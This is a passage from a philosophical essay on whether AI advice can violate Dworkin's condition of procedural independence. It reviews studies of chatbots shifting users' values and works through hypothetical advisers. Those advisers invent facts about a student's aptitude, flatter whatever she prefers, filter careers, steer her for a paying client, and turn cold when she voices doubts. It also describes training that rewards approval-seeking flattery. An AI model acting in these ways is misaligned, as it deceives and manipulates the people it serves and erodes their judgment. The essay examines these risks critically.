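|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe kind, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Typically, a user asked whether she was in the wrong or what she should do, Claude called her partner "toxic" or wrote her a message to send, and she accepted the answer with little argument. Claude seldom had to push these verdicts, because users asked for them.

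Signs of actual distortion were much rarer. The researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, where people had sent messages that Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". They found no signs of distorted value judgments in the main sample.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that an action or value judgment had become distorted, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. In these rated conversations, potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

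Neither the potential nor the actual rates measure how often Claude violates procedural independence. They can overcount violations because delegation is compatible with Dworkin's condition, as it was when Ana thought hard and decided to apply wherever her mentor told her to. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself. But the count of actual distortion is likely to miss violations, because it relies heavily on users regretting what happened and telling Claude so. It would leave out the recruit who thanks his captors. It would also leave out users influenced so thoroughly that they approve of the results, some of whom might give Claude a thumbs up.

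### What did these studies measure?

Dworkin's condition concerns endorsement, which none of these studies measured directly. The Hong Kong participants judged what other people had done. The writers gave opinions on public policy, which are first-order attitudes about what society should do. A thumbs up expresses approval of a conversation.

The values questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used seems closer, because it concerns general priorities. Participants rate how much descriptions of people with various aims are "like me". But someone can recognise that she is ambitious and wish she were not. The questionnaire measures identification in the sense of acknowledging a trait, which Christman distinguished from approving of it.

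Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, came closest to asking people whether they approved of AI's influence, in this case on how they expressed their views. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers say what they inferred about the writers. With AI help, writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers made them aware of the distortions. But they were approving of a paragraph, and a person can like how a paragraph reads without approving of any desire.

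| Study | What it measured | When | Was it approval of one's own desires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments of other people's acts | At once and after two weeks | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | Relative importance of general values | At once and one task later | No, though it asked people to describe themselves |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinions about social media | After writing | No |
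| Williams-Ceci's experiments, reported by Dolan | Opinions on public policy | After writing, and in one experiment weeks before | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Delegation, expressions of regret, ratings of conversations | Within a conversation | No |
| Röttger and colleagues | Preference between texts, objections to distortion | After writing | No, though it asked what people approved of in a text |

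### From a changed value to a violation

If a future study found that talking to a chatbot makes people approve of desires they had previously disliked, this would not be enough to show that the chatbot had violated procedural independence, because a good teacher has the same effect. In their review of research on AI persuasion, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves a person understanding why she changed her mind, from covert manipulation. A change in a rating from 7 to 6 doesn't show which of the two occurred. Jones and Bergen add that there may be no sharp line between them, for instance when someone selects facts to support a case.

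Much of what the chatbot raised in the Hong Kong experiment was relevant. A careful judge would consider whether a manager was under pressure and whether anyone can undo the harm, and a participant who had overlooked these questions may have ended up with a better opinion. But the chatbot was instructed to argue against each participant's first rating. If a participant had started at 3 instead of 7, it would have argued the opposite side about the same manager. Its choice of side did not depend on how wrong the act was, which gives some reason to suspect the influence as a whole. That reason comes from the chatbot's instructions, which the ratings don't show, and a larger change in the ratings would not strengthen it.

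A study of endorsement would have to ask about it separately from desire. For example, researchers could survey several hundred students before and after they spend some months discussing their careers with a chatbot. The survey could ask each student how much she wants to be a surgeon, whether she is glad to want it, and whether she would keep the desire if she could choose. The answers might diverge, as they do for someone who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't.

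The researchers could then vary the evidence for surgery while keeping the chatbot's encouragement the same. The chatbot would have evidence that surgery suits people like them for half the students, and evidence that it does not for the other half. If approval rose equally in both groups, the encouragement was causing the rise and the evidence made no difference. If approval rose only in the group where the evidence favored surgery, the students were probably using their judgment.

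Next, each student could see an accurate account of how the chatbot had influenced her, and say again whether she approved. The debriefing in the writing experiments did this only in part. Participants learned that the assistant was biased, but most rejected the idea that the bias had changed their own minds. So the researchers would also have to check whether each student believed the account of how she had been influenced. Finally, some months later, someone unconnected with the chatbot could give the students strong new evidence against surgery. If they responded to it less than students who had never used the chatbot, the chatbot would have damaged their ability to reconsider.

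The last test matters because an influence can violate the condition without changing anyone's answers. A student who already wants to be a surgeon, and is glad of it, might spend a year with a chatbot that praises her ambition and explains away each doubt. She might lose the ability to discover that she was wrong, but her ratings would not change, so every study described here that measures attitude change would show no effect.

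## Which kinds of AI guidance would violate the condition?

No experiment has yet measured whether an AI system changes what people approve of in themselves, so we have to reason from cases. In these cases, Ana is nineteen and talks most evenings to an AI adviser instead of her mentor. Each time, she ends up wanting to be a surgeon and is glad she wants it. The cases differ only in the adviser's part in this.

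### The aim, the endorsement, or both

An AI adviser could supply an aim and leave the person to evaluate it. For example, Ana describes a good day in the biology lab, and the AI suggests a career in surgery, which she had never considered. She judges the idea by her mother's view that work should help others, and decides she is glad to have this aim. This would not violate Dworkin's condition, because he did not require a person's desires to start with her.

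An adviser could also change only whether someone endorses a desire she already has. Suppose Ana has wanted to be a surgeon since she was twelve but thinks the wish is vain, and six weeks of conversation with the adviser leave her proud of it. Dworkin's second condition applies directly here. But Ana has had the desire for seven years and remembers why she distrusted it, so she may still notice if the new pride fits badly.

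An adviser is hardest to judge when it supplies both an ambition and the standards for judging it. If Ana asks an AI system what she should do with her life, she may later ask the same system whether that is a good thing to want. Her approval was supposed to be a check on her ambition, but when the system has supplied both the ambition and the standards, her approval is no evidence that the ambition is a good one.

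Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana judges careers by standards she got elsewhere, and would approve of 80 per cent of those that suit her and 20 per cent of those that don't. Her approval is then useful evidence, because it is four times as likely when a career suits her as when it doesn't. Now suppose the adviser also teaches her how to judge careers, and she comes to approve of 95 per cent of its suggestions whether they suit her or not. Her approval no longer adds any evidence beyond the suggestion itself.

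Supplying both a desire and the approval of it does not in itself violate the condition. Ana's mother gave her a wish to be useful and a high opinion of usefulness, and nobody objects to that. Whether an adviser violates the condition therefore depends on how it supplies them, and we can compare Dworkin's wording with three of the tests. Mele's test is whether the influence bypassed her judgment, Colburn's is whether the true explanation of her approval has to stay hidden from her, and Christman's is whether she would disown her ambition on learning its history (or, in the stricter 1991 version, would have resisted at the time).

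### Reasons, inventions and praise

In the best version, the adviser gives Ana reasons she can check. It links to surveys of how surgeons feel about their work, suggests a day in an operating theatre, and explains how to find people who left the profession. When she calls surgery noble, it asks what she means. She may take both her aim and some of her standards from the adviser, but its guidance doesn't violate the condition on any of the tests. She uses her own judgment, and she could learn the whole explanation of her approval without losing it or wanting to disown it.

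Such an adviser is harder to build than it sounds, because it could give only checkable reasons and still choose them all from one side, as James did when he argued Jacques out of his faith. Rahman and colleagues point out that even a model acting as a neutral thinking partner chooses which considerations to raise and how much attention to give each one.

Ana also needs to know when to check the advice she gets. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) contrasts AI systems with shovels and MRI scanners. Anyone can see when a shovel is damaged, and radiologists learn to recognise a scanner's known faults. AI systems mostly give no such sign when an answer is unreliable, so people rely on them too much or too little. Without warning signs, Ana can still use her own judgment, but she is poorly informed about when to use it.

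Now suppose the adviser invents facts about her aptitude. After she solves a few puzzles, it tells her that her spatial reasoning is in the top 2 per cent of applicants, although the puzzles were never scored. If her approval depends on this claim, then the approval is alien to her on the reading of Dworkin that protects the particular endorsement. On the reading that protects only her faculties, the approval is still her own, because she reasoned well from bad information.

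But a false belief about her own talent also distorts her later conclusions. When she fumbles her first practical, she will blame nerves, because she is sure she has talent. Telling her she has an aptitude she lacks therefore comes closer to damaging her faculties than the mentor's lie about how rarely surgeons regret their choice.

Her ambition passes Mele's test, since the adviser worked through her judgment and she could still give the ambition up. It fails Colburn's test if the explanation of her approval includes the fact that nobody scored the puzzles, because she could not believe that and still take comfort in the score. It also fails Christman's 1991 test, since she would have resisted if she had known. It passes his later test if she learns the truth in her fourth year and still feels that surgery is hers.

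An adviser can flatter Ana without inventing anything. She is already leaning towards surgery, and it tells her that this is a brave choice for a serious person. It would have called law or pottery brave too if she had leaned towards either. She thinks she is proud of her ambition because surgery is admirable, but a better explanation is that the adviser praises whichever option she already prefers. If she believed this, the praise would no longer support her pride, so her approval has a covert explanation.

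The historical test is much more lenient here. The ambition began with Ana, and few people would disown a career because someone had praised it too warmly. On Mele's test there is again nothing wrong, because she can still assess the ambition and drop it. Colburn's verdict seems better. Ana learns nothing about surgery from praise she would have received for any career, so if her approval rests on that praise, it is hardly a judgment about surgery.

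Many people with a flattering aunt come to no harm, though, because others contradict her. On Dworkin's wording, the adviser subverts Ana's judgment only to the extent that its praise replaces her own assessment, which is more likely if she consults nobody else.

### Filters and fees

In another version, Ana asks which careers would suit her, and the adviser shows her six without mentioning that it has left out every career that students like her seldom click on. The omitted careers include midwifery and teaching, which her mother would have named at once. All six descriptions are accurate, and Ana compares them carefully and approves of surgery as the best.

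Nobody can consider every occupation, so filtering can't itself violate the condition. A filter that removed careers closed to people with Ana's eyesight would help her judge, but this one removes options she might have preferred and leaves her believing she has made a fair comparison. On Dworkin's wording, it can subvert her judgment, as ignorance of other lives limited Vice's contented wife. Ana is better off than the wife, though, because she at least knows that other careers exist.

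Ana's case resembles adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously adjust their preferences to the options they have. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that such preferences involve covert influence, which reduces the extent to which a person has decided on them for herself. Whether this is true of Ana depends on why she approves of surgery. If she approves because she thinks it came out best in a fair comparison, she could not keep approving for that reason after learning about the filter, but she could if her reason is what she has since seen in the operating theatre.

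Whether the filter passes the historical test depends on the rule it uses to select material. The student would probably resent a filter based on other students' clicks, but not one based on her eyesight. Mele's test doesn't help here, because the student assessed everything the filter let through.

The filter could also serve someone's financial interests. Suppose a private medical college pays the adviser's owner for each applicant, and the adviser steers Ana towards surgery with arguments that are all true. A bad motive alone does not make her approval any less her own, as Gorin's example of the would-be liar showed, though most people would find this filter more sinister than the one based on clicks. If the adviser would have said the same things without the payment, Ana can object to the undisclosed payment but not to her endorsement.

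If the payment changed what Ana heard, her approval depended partly on a contract between two companies, which has no bearing on whether surgery suits her. The influence is then subversive on Dworkin's wording, as long as her approval rests on what the payment changed. Her approval also has a covert explanation, because she thinks the adviser recommended surgery on its merits. She would presumably have resisted had she known about the payment, so the ambition fails Christman's 1991 test, though it may pass the later one. We can only guess what a human mentor would have said if nobody had paid him, but an engineer could rerun Ana's conversations on a copy of the software without the commercial instructions and compare the advice.

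A commercial system might also change the customer before it sells to her. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), whose work Buijsman and colleagues discuss, found that recommender systems readily promote polarising political content early on because this makes people more likely to accept later recommendations, which they call "user tampering". An adviser that did the same to Ana might spend the autumn making her anxious about status, then in the spring correctly tell her that surgery has high status. Each argument in the spring would appeal to her values, so only someone who examined the autumn conversations could see what had gone wrong. This is the danger of an adviser supplying both the aim and the standards, and in this case the adviser's owner profits from it.

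### A companion that cools

Some people use AI systems more for company than for advice. Buijsman and colleagues cite research on Replika, a companion chatbot, in which users reported that they could no longer go for a walk without it, or that it had replaced social contact with other people. Suppose Ana's adviser is such a companion. When she talks about surgery, it answers in long, affectionate paragraphs. When she writes that she isn't sure she wants this life, it replies, "OK. Tell me when you've decided." She soon learns which messages get the warm replies. After a month she is telling it about fewer doubts, and after six months she has fewer doubts to tell it about.

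Like the mentor, the companion responds coldly to her doubts, whether good or bad, and on Dworkin's wording this is the clearest violation of the seven. She is worse off in one respect than she was with the mentor, who had other students and went home at night. The companion is there at three in the morning, when she is most likely to have doubts and least likely to have anyone else to tell.

Mele's test is hard to apply here, as it was with the mentor, because Ana was using her judgment, though under pressure. If she becomes so dependent that she can no longer consider giving up surgery, she meets the part of his test that requires being unable to shed a value, but it remains doubtful that anything bypassed her capacity to assess that value.

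Colburn's test handles this case better. Ana believes her doubts faded because they were weak. If she accepted that they faded because she was lonely on the evenings when she voiced them, she would need another reason for her approval. Under the historical test, loneliness and anxiety are emotional stresses that distort reflection, so her failure to object does not count. The companion could pass both tests only by also teaching her to welcome the treatment, perhaps by persuading her that a true friend does not indulge doubts.

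### An adviser that tells her who she is

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) follows Lara and Deckers in sorting philosophers' earlier designs for artificial moral advisers into three groups. Exhaustive systems give moral verdicts based on values their makers built in. Auxiliary systems apply values the user has typed in. Socratic systems question the user about her reasoning and leave the conclusion to her.

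An exhaustive system does the judging for Ana, which Dworkin's condition could allow if she had independently decided to defer to it. An auxiliary system takes her endorsements as given, so it could faithfully apply values that a manipulator gave her. A Socratic system affects the faculties she uses to decide what to endorse, and at its best would be one of the influences that "promote and improve" them.

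Giubilini and colleagues object that these designs treat a person's values as fixed or discoverable by looking inward, whereas people's choices and circumstances keep reshaping what they value. They propose iSAGE, a language model that its user adapts to herself with material she chooses, such as her reflections on ethics, her social media posts and records of what she does. It would infer her values from this material. Its answer would be, roughly, that someone who has made her choices puts two values above a third and would therefore probably choose one option over another. It would also report its confidence and the factors behind the answer, so that she could reject the answer.

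Their example is Alex, who cares about family but has a new job with long hours. The system would use her calendar and email to detect that she was visiting her parents less often, and would suggest a video call before her next trip. It could also tell her that over the past year she had come to value career above family, and let her decide whether she wanted that. The system is hypothetical, and its designers say nobody has tested language models for this purpose.

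People remember their own choices in self-serving ways, and records can correct their memories. If Ana says she hates competition but has entered every contest her school ever ran, it would help her to know this before choosing a profession. A system that only showed her such facts would improve her judgment.

The description becomes a problem when it is used as a standard. A person's record shows what she has done, which may differ from what she approves of. For example, a reluctant smoker's purchases would suggest that she values cigarettes. Christman's distinction between acknowledging a trait and approving of it matters here, because "you are the kind of person who puts achievement first" can start as a report and become a recommendation without anyone noticing. Giubilini and colleagues partly allow for this, because their system would point out conflicts between a person's ideals and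 her conduct and let her resolve them by changing either.

Coaching makes the problem worse. Suppose that when Ana starts using the system, she has chosen achievement over company in 55 of her last 100 choices between them. The system tells her that she puts achievement first, and suggests that she miss a friend's birthday to shadow a surgeon. She goes because she accepts this description of herself. By the following spring, she chooses achievement 80 times in 100, and the description is much more accurate than when the system first gave it. An engineer who checked the system against her recent behaviour would conclude that it described her well. Only data from before she began using it could show that her preference for achievement used to be slight.

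Giubilini and colleagues mention this danger only briefly, but it deserves more weight. They credit a reviewer with the idea that such systems might override a person's authority over herself and produce self-fulfilling prophecies. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) adds that inferred values may be inaccurate or too simple, and that arguments framed around a person's values may lower her resistance and bypass critical reflection. For example, Ana is less likely to question an argument for surgery if it begins with what she cares about.

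Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, replies that training a model on everyone's averaged preferences is worse, because it suits an average user who doesn't exist and imposes dominant norms on everybody else. Gârbacea argues that learning each user's preferences would respect their autonomy more. Gârbacea concedes that this brings risks of filter bubbles, manipulation and "value lock-in", but thinks developers can manage them by limiting personalisation. The argument is persuasive about how technical or formal an explanation should be, but less so about Ana's view of what makes a life worthwhile, because she is still forming it. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover her values for herself, and that an AI which substitutes its own value judgments for hers risks disempowering her, even when it is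 built with good intentions.

On Dworkin's wording, the guidance does not violate the condition while Ana can reject the system's description of her and sometimes does, but it does once that description becomes the standard by which she judges everything, including the description itself. Under Mele's test there is no violation, because the system addresses her judgment throughout. Under Colburn's test there is a violation if the description is self-fulfilling. Ana thinks she puts achievement first because she has always been that way, and she could not keep thinking this if she believed that a year of coaching had made it true.

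Christman's later test depends on whether Ana could sustain her ambition as part of an acceptable story of her life, but the adviser has been helping to write that story. After a year of hearing that her whole record pointed towards surgery, she will find that surgery fits the story very well. The test can still detect the influence if an adequate account of her history includes the adviser's part in telling it, and if she can consider that account without the adviser's help.

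### Where the tests disagree

In the table, "historical" means Christman's later test unless the entry mentions the 1991 version.

| What the adviser does | Dworkin's wording | Bypassing | Covert explanation | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers reasons she can check | No violation | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Invents facts about her aptitude | Violation if her approval depends on them; less clear if the condition protects only her faculties | No violation | Violation, if the explanation includes the invention | Violation only if she would disown surgery; violation on the 1991 version |
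| Flatters whatever she leans towards | Violation if the praise replaces her own assessment | No violation | Violation | Probably no violation |
| Quietly filters the careers she sees | Violation if it removes what she needs for a fair comparison | No violation | Violation if her approval rests on the comparison | Depends on the filter's rule |
| Steers her for its owner's profit | Violation if her approval rests on advice that the profit changed | No violation | Violation on the same condition | Violation only if she would disown surgery; violation on the 1991 version |
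| Withdraws warmth when she doubts | Violation | Doubtful, even if she can no longer give surgery up | Violation, unless she knows and accepts it | Violation, unless it has also shaped her view of the treatment |
| Infers her values and coaches her towards them | Violation once she can no longer question the description | No violation | Violation if coaching made the description true | Probably no violation, unless her history includes the coaching |

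Almost no AI guidance fails the bypassing test. Mele designed the test for secret brainwashing, and an adviser that works by conversation nearly always engages a person's judgment, even if it also impairs it. The companion produces Ana's approval by making her afraid to think, which is a good reason not to conclude from this test alone that AI advice poses little threat to procedural independence.

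Colburn's test finds the most violations, so it matters whether a covert explanation is a defect. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed this way. He may be right about simple preferences. If a hidden cause makes me like ice cream, I still like it, and I never claimed to have a reason. But an endorsement is a judgment that a desire is worth having, and people normally have reasons for it. If Ana's reasons aren't what moves her, she is mistaken about why she made the judgment, and her approval loses much of the authority Dworkin gave it.

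### How writers on AI have used the theory

Most work that applies autonomy theory to AI is about decisions, and little is about endorsement. The most direct use of Dworkin's condition comes from consumer law. In *Regulating Dark Patterns*, Brenncke (2023) treats procedural independence as one of two core conditions of autonomy, citing Dworkin among others. Procedural independence concerns a person's relations with others, while the second condition, self-determination, concerns her relation to herself. Dark patterns are online designs such as hidden fees, pre-ticked boxes and subscriptions easy to start but hard to cancel.

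Brenncke sorts these designs into six categories of autonomy violation:

- undermining information that the law requires a business to give
- deception
- getting people to agree to contracts without reflection
- putting obstacles in the way of a choice
- presenting options in a way that isn't neutral
- manipulation

He derives his account of autonomous decisions from the assumption in European consumer law that people can attend to information, understand it, consider it and decide on the basis of it. At least for shoppers, this comes closer to the principle Dworkin wanted than most lists of influences that seem objectionable.

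Several of Ana's advisers fall under Brenncke's categories. The invented score is deception, and the list of six careers is a non-neutral presentation. But his scheme protects particular decisions, such as whether to subscribe, so it could miss a companion that spends a year making Ana proud of her ambition without ever leading her into an uninformed purchase.

Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, also use the term and cite Dworkin's 1976 paper, but they apply the term to the procedure by which people come to identify a desire as their own. This use is closer to his authenticity condition and leaves out the requirement that nothing has subverted the procedure. Their main contribution is a set of questions about autonomy that developers and auditors can ask at each stage of building a machine learning system. They also warn that unrepresentative data can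 narrow a system's results while its users believe the results cover every option, as happened to Ana with the six careers.

Buijsman and colleagues come closest to the problem of endorsement. Following the philosophers Christman and Prunkl, they define autonomy as deciding and acting on values that are significantly one's own. They examine professionals who use AI to support decisions, such as doctors and judges. Autonomy can vary by domain, so a doctor might lose it in diagnosis and keep it everywhere else. They distinguish a loss of competence from a loss of authenticity, and consider the second worse. Removing the AI system may restore a lost skill, but a person may not notice that her values have changed, and afterwards it is hard to say which of them were authentic to begin with.

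They present this concern with history as a correction to older theories, including Dworkin's, which they describe as making authenticity depend on how a person's attitudes fit together. That description fits Frankfurt better than Dworkin, whose second condition already concerned how an endorsement came about.

Their own condition is that a person should in principle be able to become aware of a shift in her values, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her central commitments. This is a plausible minimum, but it is weaker than Colburn's test, because Ana may know that she is prouder of her ambition than she was a year ago and still be wrong about why.

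### When nobody intends the influence

Ana's adviser could learn to flatter her without anyone deciding that it should, even if everyone involved sincerely wanted it to be helpful. In the usual way of training AI assistants, which Sharma and colleagues describe, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Suppose that some trial responses to a doubtful student reassure her and others take the doubt seriously. If people prefer the reassuring ones even slightly, training will make reassurance more common.

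Better instructions for the scoring model may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to disempower the user. They point out that most preference data record what people like in the short term.

This drift differs from the case of the careless university department, whose habits did not get better at producing approval. Training for approval keeps whatever wins approval, so it can arrive at the methods a skilled manipulator would have chosen, although nobody has chosen them. It also does not distinguish liking a reply from endorsing its effects on oneself. When Ana gives a reply a thumbs up at eleven at night, she is reacting to the reply, and she may not endorse being the sort of person such replies produce. *The Philosophic Turn for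 AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar complaint about recommender systems, which use momentary desires to keep people engaged and change their views as a by-product. It argues that a stream of momentary desires does not make a view a person's own.

Legal definitions have begun to cover unintended effects. Brenncke reports that the European Union's Digital Services Act defines dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". Similarly, some philosophical theories of manipulation require an intention and others only carelessness, and Buijsman and colleagues think their worry about changed values stands under either kind of theory.

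A violation here does not require intention, just as it did not in the case of the careless department. Nor is intention enough for a violation. In Colburn's example, a friend lends me a recording of Handel in the hope of getting me hooked, and my new taste for Handel is perfectly healthy.

Unplanned influence can also be harmless. Nobody instructed the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment to change people's priorities, but all three companies' models shifted those priorities in much the same direction. The shift soon faded, and nothing in the results suggests that it impaired anyone's ability to judge.

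### Many acceptable steps

An adviser could also influence Ana without doing anything as blatant as inventing a score. It might be a little warmer about surgery than about other careers, and a little quicker to answer a doubt than to explore it. No single conversation would trouble anyone. But suppose each one makes her 1 per cent less likely to raise the next doubt she has. If they talk most evenings, they will have had 200 conversations in less than a year, and she will then be about 13 per cent as likely to raise a doubt as she was at the start (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13).

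This kind of influence can also build on itself. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that repeated shifts a person doesn't notice could add up to a lasting change in her values. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. Sharma and colleagues add that someone who acts on distorted values ends up in situations that reflect them. Ana drops the choir to make time for chemistry, and her new friends all want to be doctors. By June she has plenty of evidence that surgery suits her, and some of it is good, but most of it exists because she took the adviser's earlier suggestions.

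An assistant that handles Ana's daily affairs might remove some of the occasions when she would have noticed. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, argue that AI assistants increasingly anticipate, or "intercept", what people would otherwise have started themselves. If the assistant declines the choir's invitation because Ana has turned down the last three, she never has the moment of regret when she might have asked herself what she was doing.

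The tests handle single influences better than long series of them. None of the 200 conversations bypasses Ana's judgment, and she could accept an explanation of what happened in any one of them. Only an explanation of the whole year might trouble her. The historical test does consider the whole year, but Ana answers it after the year has already changed her. If someone had asked her each month whether she accepted the latest small change, she might have said yes every time, even though she would have refused the whole change if she had seen it at once the previous September.

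That pattern alone cannot violate the condition, because a good education follows it too. A student who spends five years learning to love mathematics might also have refused the whole change at the start.

The difference is in what could have changed the course of the series. If the student had turned out to hate proofs or have no talent for them, a good teacher would have noticed and changed the later lessons. Suppose that in February Ana had fainted in the operating theatre, or had met three surgeons who wished they had taught biology. The year was an education if the adviser would have explored what this meant and her approval could have weakened as a result. But if the adviser would have gently explained away each setback, her approval in June did not depend on what happened in February, and the adviser subverted her judgment over the year, even if no single conversation was bad enough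 for her to complain about.

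## Do disclosure, consent and the chance to leave cure the problem?

Ana's adviser could come with a notice explaining how it influences her, a consent form, and a button that closes her account. People already encounter measures like these when they shop or share personal data, but it is less clear that they can protect someone's approval of her own aims.

### Telling her about the influence

Disclosure helps against any influence that has to stay hidden to work, such as an adviser's habit of praising whatever Ana leans towards. It also helps to tell her that a medical college pays the adviser's owner, or that the adviser has shown her only six careers, since she can then ask what it left out.

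The notice has to be specific, though. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* compares a general warning that an AI system may contain nudges to the cookie banners on European websites, which give the public hardly any control. It adds that personalised influence is hard to expose, because people who see different things have no shared experience to complain about. Ana can't check whether her adviser favours surgery by asking a classmate whose adviser talks to him about law. She could make better use of a notice that the adviser had explored 3 of the last 40 doubts she raised and talked her out of the other 37.

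Knowing about an influence may not weaken it. Ana may know that her companion turns cool when she has doubts, and still keep quiet at three in the morning because she wants the company. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the European Union's AI Act, covers techniques that people are aware of but "not able to control or resist". According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, chatbots and deepfakes may distort people's behaviour despite a notice. In the writing experiments, warnings about a biased assistant did not stop it from shifting opinions.

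Suppose Ana is 90 per cent sure about a career in surgery and learns from a notice that the adviser has raised her confidence. She doesn't know whether she would otherwise have been 80 per cent sure or 50, so she can't subtract the adviser's effect. She might overcorrect and drop a career that suits her. She would do better to collect fresh evidence, which the notice doesn't supply.

Disclosure works best early because, in the first week, Ana can still judge the notice by standards she brought with her. After a year, the adviser may have taught her how to judge it, as the mentor did in the version of the example where Ana learned everything at thirty and wrote to thank him.

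### Agreeing in advance

Suppose Ana puts off her coursework and dislikes this about herself. She asks the adviser to coach her out of it, and agrees that it may nag her, praise her for starting early and be curt when she makes excuses. Six weeks later she enjoys starting early. The adviser has used warmth and coldness on her, much as the companion did, but she chose this treatment while thinking clearly and for her own purpose, like the smoker who hired a hypnotist.

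Prior consent, unlike disclosure, can therefore authorise an influence that doesn't work by giving reasons. The AI Act leaves room for this too. Under Recital 29, its ban on manipulation should not affect lawful medical practices such as psychological treatment, when practitioners follow medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent.

But suppose the coaching also leaves Ana thinking that rest is for people who aren't serious, and she gives up the choir. She never agreed to that. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends AI advisers that learn a user's values and base their advice on them, but he concedes that it may be hard to predict how such a system will behave or influence someone once it has adapted to her. He replies that this problem is old, since advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family already influence us, often without our consent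 or oversight. That may show that a personal adviser is no worse than an advertisement, but Ana's consent still does not cover changes that nobody could have described to her.

Consent can, however, cover some changes a person did not foresee. Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that someone trying to acquire a new value acts on reasons she does not yet fully grasp. A person who takes a course to learn to love music can't yet know what loving it will be like, and if she could consent only to values she foresaw, she could hardly consent to an education.

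A student can agree to the way a teacher will try to change her. She may agree that the teacher will play recordings for her, explain what to listen for and tolerate her disagreement, and that she may stop coming. Her consent then covers any change these methods produce, even one that surprises her, but not changes the teacher produces by other means. Ana agreed to let her adviser be curt about coursework. If the adviser argued with her about rest and changed her mind, she has little to complain about. If it became curt whenever she mentioned choir practice, it went beyond what she agreed to.

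The adviser might also have been the one to propose the coaching. After a month of praising discipline, it asks Ana whether she would like help becoming more ambitious, and she says yes. A recommendation alone doesn't invalidate consent, since patients can validly consent to treatments recommended by the doctors who carry them out. But consent can authorise an influence only if it rests on an independent endorsement. Ana's consent counts if she had wanted to be more ambitious for years and the adviser noticed, but not if a month of its indiscriminate praise produced the wish. A fair test is whether she would have accepted the same offer in September from someone with no connection to the adviser.

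Asking her again every month doesn't fully solve this. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* warns that decision aids could shape the criteria people use to evaluate choices, including whether to keep using the aid. Ana's first consent is her most independent but her least informed. By the time she knows what the coaching does to her, it has affected how she judges it. She could partly avoid this problem by setting a condition at the start. For example, she might decide in September to stop the coaching if she goes a month without seeing her choir friends, and ask her mother to hold her to it.

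Lang argues that users can't coherently use personalisation to subject themselves to a dictatorial assistant that disregards their perspective. He compares this to Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. Dworkin thought an autonomous person could be a slave, so he would not accept this as a general limit on autonomy. But Lang may be making a narrower point, that an assistant that ignores Ana's perspective is no longer advising her by her own values, even if she freely decided to obey it.

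### Leaving, or asking someone else

The chance to leave matters most when an influence works by continuous pressure. In the case where Ana spent months in general practice and then returned to surgery, she had somewhere to form a second opinion. A month without the adviser could give her a smaller chance to do the same. If she writes down what she thinks of surgery before and after the month, and spends part of it volunteering on a ward, she will have two judgments to compare.

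An exit button protects a user much less if she never wants to press it. The recruit in the closed community stayed after his captors unlocked the gate, because by then he was glad to be there. Leaving may also be harder than pressing a button suggests, because a lonely user who closes her AI companion account loses much of the company she has.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* proposes that people should own their AI systems, control how they are configured and choose among competing ones. Ownership would protect Ana from a company that changed her adviser without asking her, and would let her switch companies without losing her records. But if her records include the old adviser's description of her as someone who puts achievement first, the new adviser will start from a description that a year of coaching helped make true. Competition could also reward flattery, since the proposal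 mentions compatibility with the user's personality as something for systems to compete on.

Independent advice gives Ana a point of view that the first adviser did not shape, which the button does not. It helps against filters, inventions and one-sided arguments, because another adviser can mention midwifery or ask who scored the puzzles. How much it helps depends on how independent it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser wrongly recommends surgery to 20 out of every 100 students whom surgery doesn't suit. If a second adviser errs equally often but independently, both will be wrong about only 4 of the 100. If the second learned from the same data and errs about the same students, both will be wrong about 20, and Ana learns nothing from their agreement.

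The danger is real, since developers may train different models on much the same material. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in a similar direction. Ana's new friends are no better a check if she met them all through activities the adviser suggested. Her mother is a better check. She has strong opinions about useful work, but they are not the adviser's, and she has no reason to care whether Ana keeps her subscription.

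### Advisers that argue back

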